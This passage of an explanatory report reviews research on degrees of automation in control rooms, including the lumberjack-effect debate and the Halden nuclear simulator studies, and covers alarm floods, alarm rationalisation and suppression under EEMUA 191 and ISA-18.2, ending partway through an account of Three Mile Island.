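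The benefit in routine operation is well supported. The harms to manual performance and situation awareness are less certain, because the researchers tested only for effects in the direction they expected. In a test that allows for effects in either direction, chance alone would produce results at least as strong about 6% of the time for manual performance and about 10% of the time for situation awareness, both above the usual 5% threshold. The 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris has one of the stronger results on each measure, with a tau of −0.84 on both.

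The meta-analysis also identified a boundary between automation that helps people interpret a situation and automation that chooses what to do. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of it, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a failure, a far worse trade-off than in the full set. The proposed explanation is that people remember what they work out for themselves better than what they are given. An operator who has to choose which valve to close must think about how the pipes connect, and can use that knowledge later if the software fails.

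That explanation is plausible, but only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, with taus of −0.82 and −1. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran both. Designers can reasonably worry about the boundary, but the figure of −0.90 makes it look much better established than it is.

Below the boundary, the meta-analysis found no safe degree of automation. Each increase seemed to carry some risk, which weakens the advice to choose a medium level. The meta-analysis instead recommended that people keep some role in choosing and carrying out actions wherever having to take over from the automation would be a serious concern.

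### Do professional crews show the same trade-off?

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. These four involved airline pilots, air traffic controllers and two groups of military personnel, one of which had no expertise in the task. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured manual performance after a failure, and it found no significant effect. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the evidence provides little information about complex work.

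The military and air traffic experiments provide little evidence for or against the lumberjack effect. Endsley, who defends the effect, has noted that one of the military experiments had six participants and the other only three at each level of automation. The air traffic experiment had 20 controllers, who tended to do better without the unreliable aid, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

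Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then reported a test with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power station. Eight crews of three worked with a computerised procedure system at four degrees of automation, from manual to highly automated. In the scenario, the crew first spent about half an hour on a routine test of the pressure relief system, opening and closing 16 small pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The procedure system could not continue because the conditions for its next step were not met. The crew had to close a separate block valve.

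A disturbance elsewhere in the plant then triggered the relief system again, and an automatic shutdown of the reactor later did the same. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to avoid losing coolant. Four variants of the scenario used different faulty valves and disturbances.

The crews' measured situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, while their workload and their handling of the stuck valve did not change significantly. According to the lumberjack effect, crews with more automation should instead have known less about the plant and handled the failure worse.

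The operators themselves were less positive. In earlier slides, apparently about the same experiment, Jamieson and Skraaning reported that operators rated their cooperation with the automation as worse and felt more out of the loop at higher degrees of automation. Both effects were large, with the degree of automation accounting for about 41% of the variation in the cooperation ratings and about 20% in the out-of-the-loop ratings.

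### The objections, and how well they hold

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. Their first objection is that the effect concerns people who lose the help of automation or get wrong advice from it. In the experiment, a valve in the plant failed while the procedure system worked as designed. A working aid for managing faults might well improve how people handle a stuck valve.

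This objection is only partly convincing. The procedure system had stopped, so the crews had to take over from it, even though its software was sound. Endsley, who agrees with most of the other criticisms, rejects this one because many real automation failures begin this way. Still, the crews kept a working display of the procedure and received no wrong advice, so the experiment provides little evidence about operators whose diagnostic software points them to the wrong valve.

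Wickens and colleagues also note that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures. An earlier experiment, described by Jamieson and Skraaning, partly fills this gap. In this 2002 test on a simulator belonging to the French electricity company EDF, routine performance was more efficient with automated procedures, while failure performance, awareness and workload did not differ. But most of the participants were engineers who worked alone, they did not have to use the procedure system, and judging by the statistics, there were apparently only six of them.

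The dispute over situation awareness is about how to measure it. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Endsley adds that operators may have worked out what mattered only by the end of the scenario, too late to help them during the failure.

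Jamieson and Skraaning answer that no measure of awareness is fully validated for process control, and that pausing a simulator to ask questions disturbs the work. They designed the ratings as a cheaper substitute for tracking operators' eyes. Eye tracking had agreed moderately well with pause-and-ask tests in two studies, which supports eye tracking but does not show that the ratings measure the same thing. The rise in awareness is probably best read as better knowledge of which measurements mattered. Automated procedures could plausibly teach crews that, even if the procedures also made crews slower to notice a change.

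Eight crews is also a very small sample. If each crew works with two degrees of automation, an experiment of this size has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two degrees only if the average difference is at least slightly larger than its standard deviation across crews. It could easily miss a smaller effect that still mattered for safety. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions in their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios and again found no effect on response time or task performance. They put the power of this larger analysis at 94%. This makes a large effect less likely, but the figure depends on the effect size they assumed.

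Endsley points out that every scenario involved a stuck relief valve. After the first one, a crew had good reason to expect another, whereas a real takeover usually comes as a surprise. The researchers reply that crews did not simply learn the answer, because some never found the block valve solution and others found it late or had to rediscover it in the next scenario. This shows that the task stayed difficult, but crews could still have expected the fault. A single missed alarm had put most of the students with the diagnostic aid on their guard.

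Endsley also cites her classification of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, in which she attributed 58% to lost awareness or to pilots being out of the loop. These cases show that experienced professionals can lose track of an automated system. Like other accident records, however, they cannot show whether a higher degree of automation makes this more likely.

The two sides also disagree about what would refute the lumberjack effect. Endsley treats it as a tendency, so a few experiments that don't find it prove little. Jamieson and Skraaning treat it as a general prediction that should also hold in realistic conditions. Endsley is right that one null result cannot overturn a tendency. But designers can get little guidance from this one until somebody establishes when it applies, because it may disappear with good displays, a different task or an experienced crew.

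### What counts as an automation failure

The argument about the stuck valve led to a broader one about what researchers mean by failure. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that some definitions are too narrow and others too broad to test predictions about people. Researchers who count only breakdowns of the automation itself ignore many of the events that operators face. But if every unexpected action counts, two experiments on automation failure may have almost nothing in common.

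*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) sets out a proposed classification of failures based on how they come about.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | The automation itself breaks down or loses power | A level controller stops moving its valve |
| Systemic failure | The automation runs, but with bad inputs, hidden faults or conflicts with other automation | A controller holds the level steady while a pipe leaks |
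| Interaction breakdown | The design misleads operators or hides what the automation is doing | A loop changes mode without telling the operator |
| Human or organisational slip | People set up, understand or use the automation wrongly | An operator enters a set value for the wrong mode |

On this view, the stuck relief valve case counts as a systemic failure, because the procedure system was sound but could not deal with the state of the plant. Skraaning's example from aviation is the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the automation followed its design but unreliable input made it uncontrollable.

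The classification helps explain why laboratory results may not apply in a control room. The user of an aid that switches off at least knows that it has gone, but an operator whose controller is masking a leak first has to discover that there is anything to take over. Researchers have mostly studied the simpler case. In a review of research on automated driving, Kanaan and Donmez could classify 93 studies, only two of which used systemic failures.

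Endsley objects that the classification mixes causes with effects. For example, if badly designed buttons lead an operator to switch off a controller by accident, the event fits two categories. She also points out that nobody has shown that people respond differently to the different types. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wants a still wider view that covers whole systems of several people and machines. Skraaning and Jamieson accept that the categories overlap, but want them narrow enough to test in experiments.

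### Newer tests

Halden researchers have begun to test systemic failures directly. Skraaning describes experiments in which operators work alone on a simulator of a small modular reactor. In the scenarios, the automation may keep working towards its set targets without detecting a fault, prevent the operator from seeing the fault, or counteract another automatic system. The researchers aim first to find out whether such failures harm performance, and second to test ways to help. IFE (2024), the Norwegian institute that runs the Halden laboratory, listed a second experiment in this series on the programme for a May 2025 meeting.

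Other nuclear studies have compared degrees of automation while the automation was working. Tao and colleagues (2021) compared paper, electronic and computer-based versions of emergency procedures. The more automated versions improved performance and reduced mental workload, but lowered operators' situation awareness. The lumberjack effect predicts this pattern, but the Halden result on awareness was the opposite, even though both studies tested the same general kind of aid in the same industry. Differences in the displays or in how the researchers measured awareness could explain the conflict.

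In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation*, Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) had student novices carry out an emergency procedure with two kinds of automation. One waited for approval before each action, and the other went ahead unless the participant stopped it. Overall workload did not differ significantly, but participants rated time pressure at 28 out of 100 when they had to object in time, compared with 19 when the automation waited for approval. More automation does not always make a supervisor's work easier, because a person with a veto has to decide before the machine acts.

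Designers still rely on the older findings. Choi and Kim recommend less automation for emergency procedures than for normal ones, to keep operators in the loop, and cite Endsley and Kiris's 1995 navigation experiment in support. Their proposal is sensible for reactors that can stay safe for days without human action, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Practitioners in other industries have found levels of automation hard to use. Jamieson and Skraaning report that several airlines dropped rigid definitions of levels because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that fit no single ranking. When a speaker at a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling asked whether anyone found the concept useful, nobody said yes.

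### How much of the trade-off survives

Nobody in the dispute seriously contests that automation helps during routine operation. Studies of students doing laboratory tasks provide reasonable evidence that relying on automation makes people perform worse when it fails, particularly if it had been choosing their actions for them. This effect remains unproven among professional crews. The Halden results make a large and universal effect unlikely for procedure systems, but they do not rule out a moderate one, and they provide little evidence about aids that give wrong advice.

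Bainbridge's argument could hold even if the degree of automation turned out to predict performance poorly. A company can automate a great deal and still keep its operators informed and practised, or automate little and leave them idle. A lower degree of automation therefore does not guarantee that operators can take over.

A decisive test would give professional crews one unexpected failure after the automation had worked reliably for a long time, and would also measure their routine performance. Each crew can be surprised only once, so researchers would need different crews for each degree of automation. The Halden experiment had eight crews, but researchers would need about 34 for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two degrees of automation, and about 128 for half a standard deviation.

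## Alarm floods and alarm management

Operators who have to take over from automation usually learn of the problem from an alarm, and often from many at once. An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. Most alarms in a flood are accurate, but few help the operator find the cause.

### How one fault raises hundreds of alarms

Suppose a refinery unit has 100 measurements, each with alarms for low, very low, high and very high values. The feed pump fails and a trip shuts down the furnace. Flows stop, temperatures and pressures fall, and 60 of the measurements drop below both of their low limits. The operator receives 120 alarms because one pump failed, and more from equipment that stops as a result.

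Engineers choose alarm limits for normal running, and in a basic system these limits stay active after a shutdown. Zero flow in a pipe, for example, is normal after a shutdown but still sets off the alarm meant to detect a fault during operation. A trip that works as designed can therefore cause an alarm flood. Some alarms stay on for as long as the equipment is idle, and the operator has to search among them for new ones.

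Other alarms chatter, meaning they repeat. If a reading hovers near its limit and small fluctuations push it over the limit every ten seconds, a single sensor raises 60 alarms in ten minutes.

Plants have so many alarms partly because software made them easy to add. On the old wall panels, each alarm needed a lamp, wiring and space, so engineers sometimes had to remove one to make room for another. In a distributed control system, an engineer only has to type in a limit. Installers often set alarms at 20% and 80% of a sensor's range out of habit, and safety reviews and past mistakes led companies to add more. Offshore Engineer's *Cause for alarm* describes a platform with over 10,000 alarms on about 5,000 measured points. Operators facing an alarm flood may give up on the alarm system and acknowledge alarms without looking at them.

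### Working through the queue

Suppose alarms arrive at ten a minute and each takes the operator 30 seconds. The operator can handle two a minute, so the backlog grows by eight a minute:

backlog = (arrival rate − handling rate) × time = (10 − 2) × 10 = 80 alarms after ten minutes

| Minutes | Alarms received | Alarms handled | Backlog | Wait for the newest alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 4 minutes |
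| 5 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20 minutes |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 40 minutes |

If the flood stops after ten minutes, the operator needs another 40 minutes to clear the backlog. The fuel tank in the British storage guidance overflows seven minutes after its alarm. If that alarm arrived just under two minutes into this flood and the operator took alarms in order, the tank would overflow at about the time the operator got to the alarm.

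Operators do better if they deal with the most important alarms first. A common guideline is to give 5% of alarms high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. If a flood with this mix brings ten alarms a minute and each takes 30 seconds to handle, high-priority alarms take up a quarter of the operator's time, and high- and medium-priority alarms together take up all of it. The operator never gets to the low-priority alarms, so an important alarm wrongly given low priority may go unread.

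An operator can read an alarm and take a simple action in thirty seconds. Diagnosis takes longer, and Bridges and colleagues allow ten minutes for it in a complex process. But an operator who realises that a feed pump has failed can dismiss most of the later alarms together, which saves a lot of time. The operator can then easily mistake a second, unrelated fault for another effect of the first.

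### Flood thresholds and target rates

Three documents set the usual targets. EEMUA 191, the British guide, first appeared in 1999 and is now in its fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The International Society of Automation (ISA) published its standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009, updated it in 2016, and later began work on a third revision. The international standard IEC 62682 is adapted from the 2009 ISA standard. Its current edition, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), includes minor technical changes based on ISA's 2016 update.

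The documents have similar targets because their committees drew on one another's work. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives the rates in the table below. The flood definition comes from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), which combined the 2016 ISA standard with EEMUA's guide. All rates are for one operator's console.

| Situation | Alarms in ten minutes | Source |
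|---|---|---|
| Steady running | Goal of fewer than 1; 2 is manageable; 5 is probably too many | EEMUA 191, 1999 edition |
| Steady running | 1 to 2 | ISA-18.2 |
| First ten minutes after an upset | Fewer than 10 is manageable; more than 20 is hard to cope with | EEMUA 191, 1999 edition |
| Any ten minutes | Fewer than 10 | ISA-18.2 |
| Flood begins | More than 10 | ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191 |
| Flood ends | Fewer than 5 | ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191 |

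The gap between the last two thresholds stops a flood from seeming to end and restart whenever the alarm rate dips. Suppose a console receives 4, 35, 18, 8, 6 and 3 alarms in successive ten-minute periods. The flood starts in the second period and lasts through the fifth, so it covers 40 minutes, although only two of those periods had more than ten alarms.

Companies need the flood measure because a daily average can hide a flood completely. A console that receives all of its 144 daily alarms in a single ten-minute flood has the same average as one that receives an alarm every ten minutes. EEMUA's current guide uses more than a single average to class an alarm system as overloaded, reactive, stable or robust.

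The targets come from committees of practitioners more than from experiments. *Alarming performance* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1998) summarised an HSE-commissioned survey of alarm systems in chemical and power plants a year before the first EEMUA guide. Emerson, which makes control systems, considers the published targets a reasonable starting point but wants more human factors research to validate them.

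Plants have often missed the targets. Chemical Processing reports that an HSE survey found an average of five alarms every ten minutes, with monthly peaks of 31 to 50 at nearly all consoles. The Abnormal Situation Management consortium, an industry research group, surveyed 37 consoles and found an average of 2.3 in normal operation.

### Experiments at different alarm rates

The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of operating companies and control system suppliers, asked Louisiana State University to test the targets. In the first study, students handled 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms in ten minutes on a pipeline simulator. Their response times were about the same up to 10 alarms but significantly longer at 20. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010) also found that a display that grouped alarms by category made responses significantly faster.

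In the second study, *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, Buddaraju, Harvey and Knapp (2011) collected data from 25 professional pipeline and refinery operators. The operators worked through one-hour scenarios with 15, 20, 25 or 30 alarms every ten minutes, in the usual mix of priorities. According to *Chemical Processing*, they took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest.

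At 15 alarms every ten minutes, the operators spent nearly half their time on alarms. At 30, they had about 13 minutes of work for every ten minutes, so a queue formed. They responded to high- and medium-priority alarms about as quickly as before by spending less time on low-priority ones. Buddaraju (2011), in a thesis with the same title, found a significant difference in response time between 25 and 30 alarms every ten minutes.

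These results suggest that a trained operator can handle more than ten alarms in ten minutes, at least for an hour. However, the operators had no other work, so the experiment shows an upper limit. In a real upset, they would also be adjusting the plant and talking to colleagues outside. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, ten alarms in ten minutes is achievable only for short periods and only if the alarms are simple. The experiments measured how quickly and accurately operators dealt with each alarm, but an operator could do well on both measures without finding a common cause behind 120 alarms.

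When the professionals repeated part of the students' test, both groups performed about equally at ten alarms in ten minutes, but the professionals were about twice as fast at 20 alarms. Assessing operators on quiet days may therefore not reveal the value of experience.

Grouping alarms by priority helped the professionals less than the students, although 80% of the professionals preferred it. It may have helped them less because only 5% of their alarms had high priority, compared with a third of the students'. Professionals who received 30 alarms every ten minutes still got fewer high-priority alarms than students who received 10 in the same time.

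### One alarm, from philosophy to monitoring

IEC 62682 treats alarm management as a cycle that continues for the life of the plant. It begins with an alarm philosophy, a document in which the company defines an alarm, explains how to set priorities and says who may change or hide an alarm. The most important rule is that every alarm must require a response. Siemens (2021), another control system manufacturer, derives this rule from ISA's definition of an alarm as something that requires a timely response. Events that require no action from the operator belong in a log.

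The next step is rationalisation, in which operators and engineers review every alarm. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* lists typical questions: whether the site needs the alarm, what the operator should do, what happens if the operator misses it, and how much time the operator has to respond.

One example is a low-flow alarm on a refinery furnace. A pump normally pushes 100 cubic metres of oil an hour through the furnace tubes. The alarm sounds when the flow falls to 70, and a trip cuts off the fuel at 50 because the tubes could overheat with too little oil in them. A common cause of low flow is a filter that gradually clogs, so that every minute the flow drops by another 2 cubic metres an hour. The review team records its answers for this alarm.

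| Question | Answer for the low-flow alarm |
|---|---|
| Cause | The filter before the pump is clogging |
| Consequence if nobody acts | The furnace trips and the unit stops producing |
| Response | Start the standby pump, which has its own filter |
| Time available from the alarm | (70 − 50) ÷ 2 = 10 minutes |
| Time needed | 4 minutes, including one for the flow to recover |

This alarm gives the operator enough time, so the team keeps it. If the pump stops suddenly, however, the flow passes both limits within seconds and only the trip can protect the furnace. The team removes a low-pressure alarm at the pump outlet as redundant because it has the same cause and response. It also removes a high-flow alarm because nobody can say what an operator should do about it.

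The team then sets the priority. EEMUA's guide includes a method that combines the severity of the consequence with the time available to respond. A furnace trip is costly but safe, and ten minutes is a reasonable time, so the team chooses medium priority. If half the alarms in a plant had high priority, operators would still not know which to deal with first.

Small fluctuations could still make the alarm repeat. If the reading varies by two cubic metres an hour either side of the true flow, it may cross 70 many times in about two minutes as the filter clogs. A deadband prevents this by keeping the alarm on until the reading rises above a second value, such as 75. A delay can also help, by sounding the alarm only after the reading has stayed below 70 for ten seconds. The operator then loses only ten seconds out of ten minutes, but on a process with one minute to spare, the same delay would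 take a sixth of the time.

Later, the flow sensor develops a fault and keeps raising false alarms. The operator can shelve the alarm, which hides it temporarily, by entering a reason and a four-hour limit. The operator then requests a repair and watches the pump's motor current in the meantime. The alarm returns automatically after four hours. The IEC standard covers records of shelved alarms and their review at shift changes, so the next operator should know which ones are hidden.

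The alarm also has no purpose when the furnace is cold and out of use. The control system can hide it then, which engineers call suppression by design, and restore it before the furnace starts up.

Finally, the company monitors how the alarm performs. Suppose it sounded 40 times in three months, but operators needed to start the standby pump only twice. The other 38 alarms led operators to ignore it. The team investigates why the flow dipped and finds that routine feed changes often push the flow briefly below 70. The team could lower the alarm value to 64, which would still leave operators seven minutes to respond, more than the four they need. Anyone who changes the value must record the change and the reason, so that the limits can still be traced to the review.

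False alarms do serious harm by making operators distrust alarms. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton describes Hale and Glendon's 1987 proposal that after a false alarm, people first assume the next one is false too. With 38 of 40 alarms unnecessary, that assumption would nearly always be right. AIChE therefore treats rationalisation as a way to ensure that operators believe every alarm is valid and needs a response.

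### Suppression can hide the alarm that matters

Reviewing alarms one at a time does little to prevent floods. In the unit with the failed pump, each of the 120 alarms might pass the review because it is useful in normal running, but all of them would still sound together after a shutdown. ISA Interchange, the society's blog, notes that such reviews can lower the average number of alarms without controlling them during floods, when operators need help most. To prevent floods, the control system has to detect when the plant's state changes and adjust the alarms.

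The main risk of automatic alarm suppression is that it will hide an alarm that matters. Suppose an engineer decides that a stopped feed pump means the furnace is out of use, and suppresses the low-flow alarm whenever the pump stops. This works during every planned shutdown. But if the pump fails while the furnace is burning, the software hides the alarm just as the oil stops flowing. If the trip also fails, the operator may learn of the problem only when the tubes overheat.

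A safer rule would suppress the alarm only when both fuel valves are confirmed closed and the tubes are below, say, 150°C. The temperature limit matters because oil left standing in hot tubes can break down into solid deposits even after the burners go out. If a valve or temperature sensor fails, the alarm should stay active.

Suppression can also hide a second fault among the expected effects of the first. After a compressor trip, the software might show the trip and suppress the 50 low-flow alarms that normally follow. If one of those flows is low because a pipe has burst, that alarm is suppressed too. Replacing the alarm limits is often better than removing them. In a stopped pipe, zero flow is normal and any flow means a valve is leaking or was left open, so the alarm should sound when the flow rises.

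EEMUA's current guide addresses this risk with an example of a hazard study for suppressed alarms. In the study, a team reviews the plant's operating modes, examines each alarm it proposes to hide, then reports and follows up its findings. A team studying the furnace would need to ask what else could stop the pump, and would probably find the flaw in the first rule. Engineers should also test the rule on a simulator with a second fault present, because a normal shutdown would not reveal the flaw.

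Operators should be able to see the alarms that the system has hidden. The NRC's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) compared two ways of handling less important alarms. One suppressed them but let operators call up a list, and the other moved them to a separate low-priority screen. Operators preferred suppression because the low-priority screen contained little useful information, and they could be distracted by it or read it by mistake. They did not want the alarms removed completely, because they used them to confirm what had happened.

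People also suppress alarms without permission. Stanton cites Sorkin's 1989 observation that people regularly disabled warning systems in locomotives, aircraft and process plants. IEC's standard therefore says companies should monitor for unauthorised suppression, among other things. The trip behind an alarm should remain active whatever happens to the alarm. In 1997 HSE advised that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator's response to a control system alarm.

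### Do fewer alarms lead to better responses?

Alarm counts are easy to collect, so companies often report them as evidence of success. *Emerson helps Romania's largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (Hydrocarbon Processing, July 2026) describes a project at the Petromidia refinery, where operators had routinely faced alarm floods and some alarms were permanently on. The refinery used Emerson's software to find the most troublesome alarms and brought its alarm rates within EEMUA's guidelines.

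Even a fall of more than 95% in the number of alarms does not necessarily help operators during an alarm flood. Suppose a console receives 3,000 alarms a day and ten chattering sensors cause 2,850 of them. Repairing those sensors cuts the total by 95% and is worthwhile because it removes constant interruptions, but a compressor trip still raises as many alarms as before. To find out whether operators benefit, researchers have to measure how well operators detect and diagnose faults.

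The NRC experiment tested eight alarm systems with six two-person crews of professional operators at the Halden simulator. Each crew completed 16 trials, with one simple and one complex scenario for each system. Filtering out nuisance alarms removed about 50% of the alarms, and filtering out redundant ones as well removed about 75%. The operators preferred the largest reduction, saying it made important alarms easier to identify, and they did not report losing any important information.

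However, their performance hardly changed. All the crews detected the disturbances and handled them effectively, whichever alarm system they had. The researchers considered and rejected the possibility that poorly chosen scenarios or measures had masked a difference. They concluded that the alarm systems were generally well designed and that operators compensated by getting information from other displays.

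That conclusion is reasonable, but the crews' success limits what the experiment can show. If every crew handles the fault with all the alarms present, removing three quarters of the alarms cannot help more crews succeed. Removing alarms might help more in a less well-designed control room. Six crews are also too few to reveal a modest effect, especially since the effects that did appear tended to depend on how complex the scenario was.

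A later experiment used a harder task and a much larger reduction in alarms. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021) describes a test with 11 operators from a Canadian ethylene plant. On a simulator of their process, a refrigeration compressor tripped and they had to isolate the plant. While dealing with the trip, they also had to find a valve that appeared closed on the screen but had stayed open. Each operator faced four versions of the scenario, with about 250 alarms or about five, each with and without software that carried out most of the shutdown steps.

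Removing 98% of the alarms, which left five, greatly reduced the workload operators reported, but the plant still burned off about as much gas in its flare. The researchers totalled the gas flared from the first alarm until the operator identified the faulty valve, so the total partly reflects how long the search took. Having fewer alarms therefore doesn't seem to have helped operators find the valve much sooner. Automating the shutdown reduced both workload and flaring. It cut the operator's moves from about 120 to eight, which probably left more time to look for the valve.

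The article's main result is a reduction of 35% to 70% in response time, workload and flaring, but this is the combined effect of the alarm changes and the automation, so it can't be attributed to alarm management alone. The operators also knew beforehand that the compressor would trip and that a valve would fail, but not which valve. In a real alarm flood, they would first have to suspect a second fault.

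*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest benefit for operators' success. The study tested 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, in four groups on a simulated formaldehyde plant. The first group had no alarm rationalisation, the second had rationalised alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth also had an AI system that detected faults early, warned of the consequences and proposed recovery steps. Each person dealt with two simpler faults and then a cooling failure that caused an alarm flood, during which they had to keep the reactor from overheating over a period of 18 minutes.

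Rationalised alarms made no significant difference to the error rate in the simpler faults, but in the alarm flood, significantly fewer people with rationalised alarms let the reactor overheat. The number of activated alarms hardly differed between the two groups, so the gain may have come from how the system presented them. Amazu and colleagues made 31 statistical comparisons between the groups, and one or two would be expected to look significant by chance alone. The reduction in errors was not among the strongest results, so it needs replication.

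The other results from the flood are mixed. Amazu and colleagues report that the group with rationalised alarms set the cooling less accurately and had longer recorded response times. But for this fault, "response time" meant the time of a person's last adjustment before the temperature rose sharply, so a longer time may mean that the person controlled the reactor for longer, which would be an improvement.

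Poor alarm systems can contribute to disasters. In 2018, a blowout at the Pryor Trust gas well in Oklahoma killed five workers. According to the safety consultancy exida, the US Chemical Safety Board named the lack of an alarm philosophy, alarm rationalisation and state-based alarms as contributing factors.

Researchers would need an enormous amount of data on accident rates to measure how many accidents better alarms prevent. Suppose alarms contribute to one serious accident per 1,000 plant-years, and good alarm management halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 46,000 plant-years of records with good alarm management and as many without. Companies could learn much sooner whether better alarms help by recording how often operators miss an alarm that needed action, or by testing crews on simulators with two faults at once.

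### Predicting errors and grouping alarms

If a computer could tell from operators' actions that they were about to fail, a colleague could step in. Amazu and colleagues looked for warning signs in data that a control system already records, such as alarms acknowledged, screens opened and response times. This would avoid the need for eye trackers or head-worn sensors. They used two statistical models, a Bayesian network, which represents how the measures depend on one another, and logistic regression, which gives each measure a weight.

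The Bayesian network classified 89.5% of outcomes in the test data correctly, but a model that always predicted success would have been right about 72% of the time. The network identified 78% of the failures, and 84% of its failure predictions were correct.

In both models, the number of alarms and the type of fault were the two strongest predictors. Reaction time, meaning how soon people switched the affected equipment to manual, did not help with prediction, perhaps because a quick first action can be the wrong one.

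Many alarms can overwhelm an operator, and an operator who makes mistakes also causes more alarms. The models used alarm totals from the whole scenario, including alarms that sounded after the operator had begun to fail. A useful warning system would have to predict the outcome from the first few minutes, which Amazu and colleagues would need to test separately.

The models also disagreed about which set-up works best in a flood.

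| Set-up | Chance of success in the flood, Bayesian network | Chance of success in the flood, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| No rationalisation | 22% | 31% |
| Rationalised alarms | 52% | 38% |
| Rationalised alarms and on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| The same with AI advice | 31% | 45% |

Both models rank the set-up without rationalisation last, but the Bayesian network ranks rationalised alarms alone first and logistic regression ranks AI advice first. The direct comparisons are more informative. In the two simpler faults, people with AI advice reacted sooner and recovered faster than those with the same alarms and on-screen procedures but no AI. In the flood, which people found hardest, the AI made no significant difference to errors.

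Machine learning software can also search the plant's records for alarms that usually occur together and show them as one group, so the operator sees one line for a failed compressor instead of 50 low-flow alarms. It can also compare a new flood with earlier ones. Suppose the new flood has 40 different alarms so far, an earlier compressor trip had 50, and 30 appear in both. Together the two floods have 60 different alarms, so a simple measure of their similarity is 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5. If no other past flood scores above 0.2, the software can suggest a compressor trip.

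This measure ignores the order of the alarms, although the order often helps to identify the cause. Researchers have adapted a method that biologists use to compare DNA sequences so that it finds stretches where two floods have similar alarms in a similar order. It can allow for extra or missing alarms and for small changes of order, since alarms a few seconds apart may swap places from one flood to the next. An appendix to EEMUA's guide covers intelligent fault detection, including pattern recognition, neural networks, and methods based on expert rules and models of the plant.

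Alarm floods are difficult for machine learning because a well-run plant has few examples of each kind. If a site has records of 30 floods with ten different causes, the software has on average three examples of each. Every change to the alarm limits also makes older records less comparable with new ones. Software that always chooses the closest match will suggest a familiar cause even for a fault the plant has never had, so it must be able to report that nothing matches.

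A wrong suggestion may be worse than none, since most of the students in Bahner's experiment followed their aid's wrong diagnosis. Grouping alarms carries much the same risk as suppressing them if an unrelated alarm is put under a familiar heading. The display should therefore show which alarms in the group do not fit the suggested cause, and it should keep high-priority alarms visible separately. A fair test would include floods with a wrong match and measure whether operators still found the real fault, and how much faster they worked when the match was right.

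## What happened in four failures of oversight

Real accidents tend to combine hidden faults, misleading displays, alarm floods and lost awareness, whereas researchers running an experiment choose the fault and usually test one weakness at a time. Official investigators have reconstructed the four events below in enough detail to compare the time operators had with the time they needed. If speed causes operators to lose oversight, lack of time should be the main reason they failed in these events.

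### Three Mile Island, 1979

A pressurised-water reactor heats water that stays liquid under high pressure. Pumps send this water through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water into steam that drives the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, partly full of steam, keeps the pressure steady and has a relief valve at its top. At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island lost its normal supply of water to the steam generators. The presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny established the course of the accident in its report that October.

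| Time since the feed pumps stopped | What the plant did | What the operators saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | The relief valve opened | |
| 8 seconds | The reactor shut down automatically | |
| 13 seconds | The relief valve should have closed but stuck open | A light went out, suggesting that it had closed |
| 1 minute 45 seconds | The steam generators boiled dry | They knew that the backup feed pumps had started |
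| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps began injecting water into the reactor | The level in the pressuriser was rising |
| 4½ minutes | Injection fell sharply | They stopped one pump and throttled the other |
| 8 minutes | Backup water reached the steam generators | They found two closed valves and opened them |
| 73 to 100 minutes | Steam in the coolant shook the main pumps | They switched off two pumps, then the other two |
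| 2 hours 22 minutes | The leak stopped | They closed a block valve behind the relief valve |

The first minutes were fast partly because the steam generators, made by Babcock & Wilcox, held much less water than those in most other pressurised-water reactors. Somebody had left valves closed in both backup feed lines, so the generators received no water and boiled dry in under two minutes. If they had held more water, they might still have been cooling the reactor when an operator found the closed valves six minutes later.

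The automatic systems responded fast enough. They shut down the reactor and started the emergency injection, which would have made up for the leak if the operators had left it running. But the operators believed the reactor had too much water. The pressuriser level normally shows how full the whole system is. With the leak at the top of the pressuriser, steam formed elsewhere and pushed water up into it, so the level rose as the reactor emptied. The operators had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because they would lose control of the pressure.

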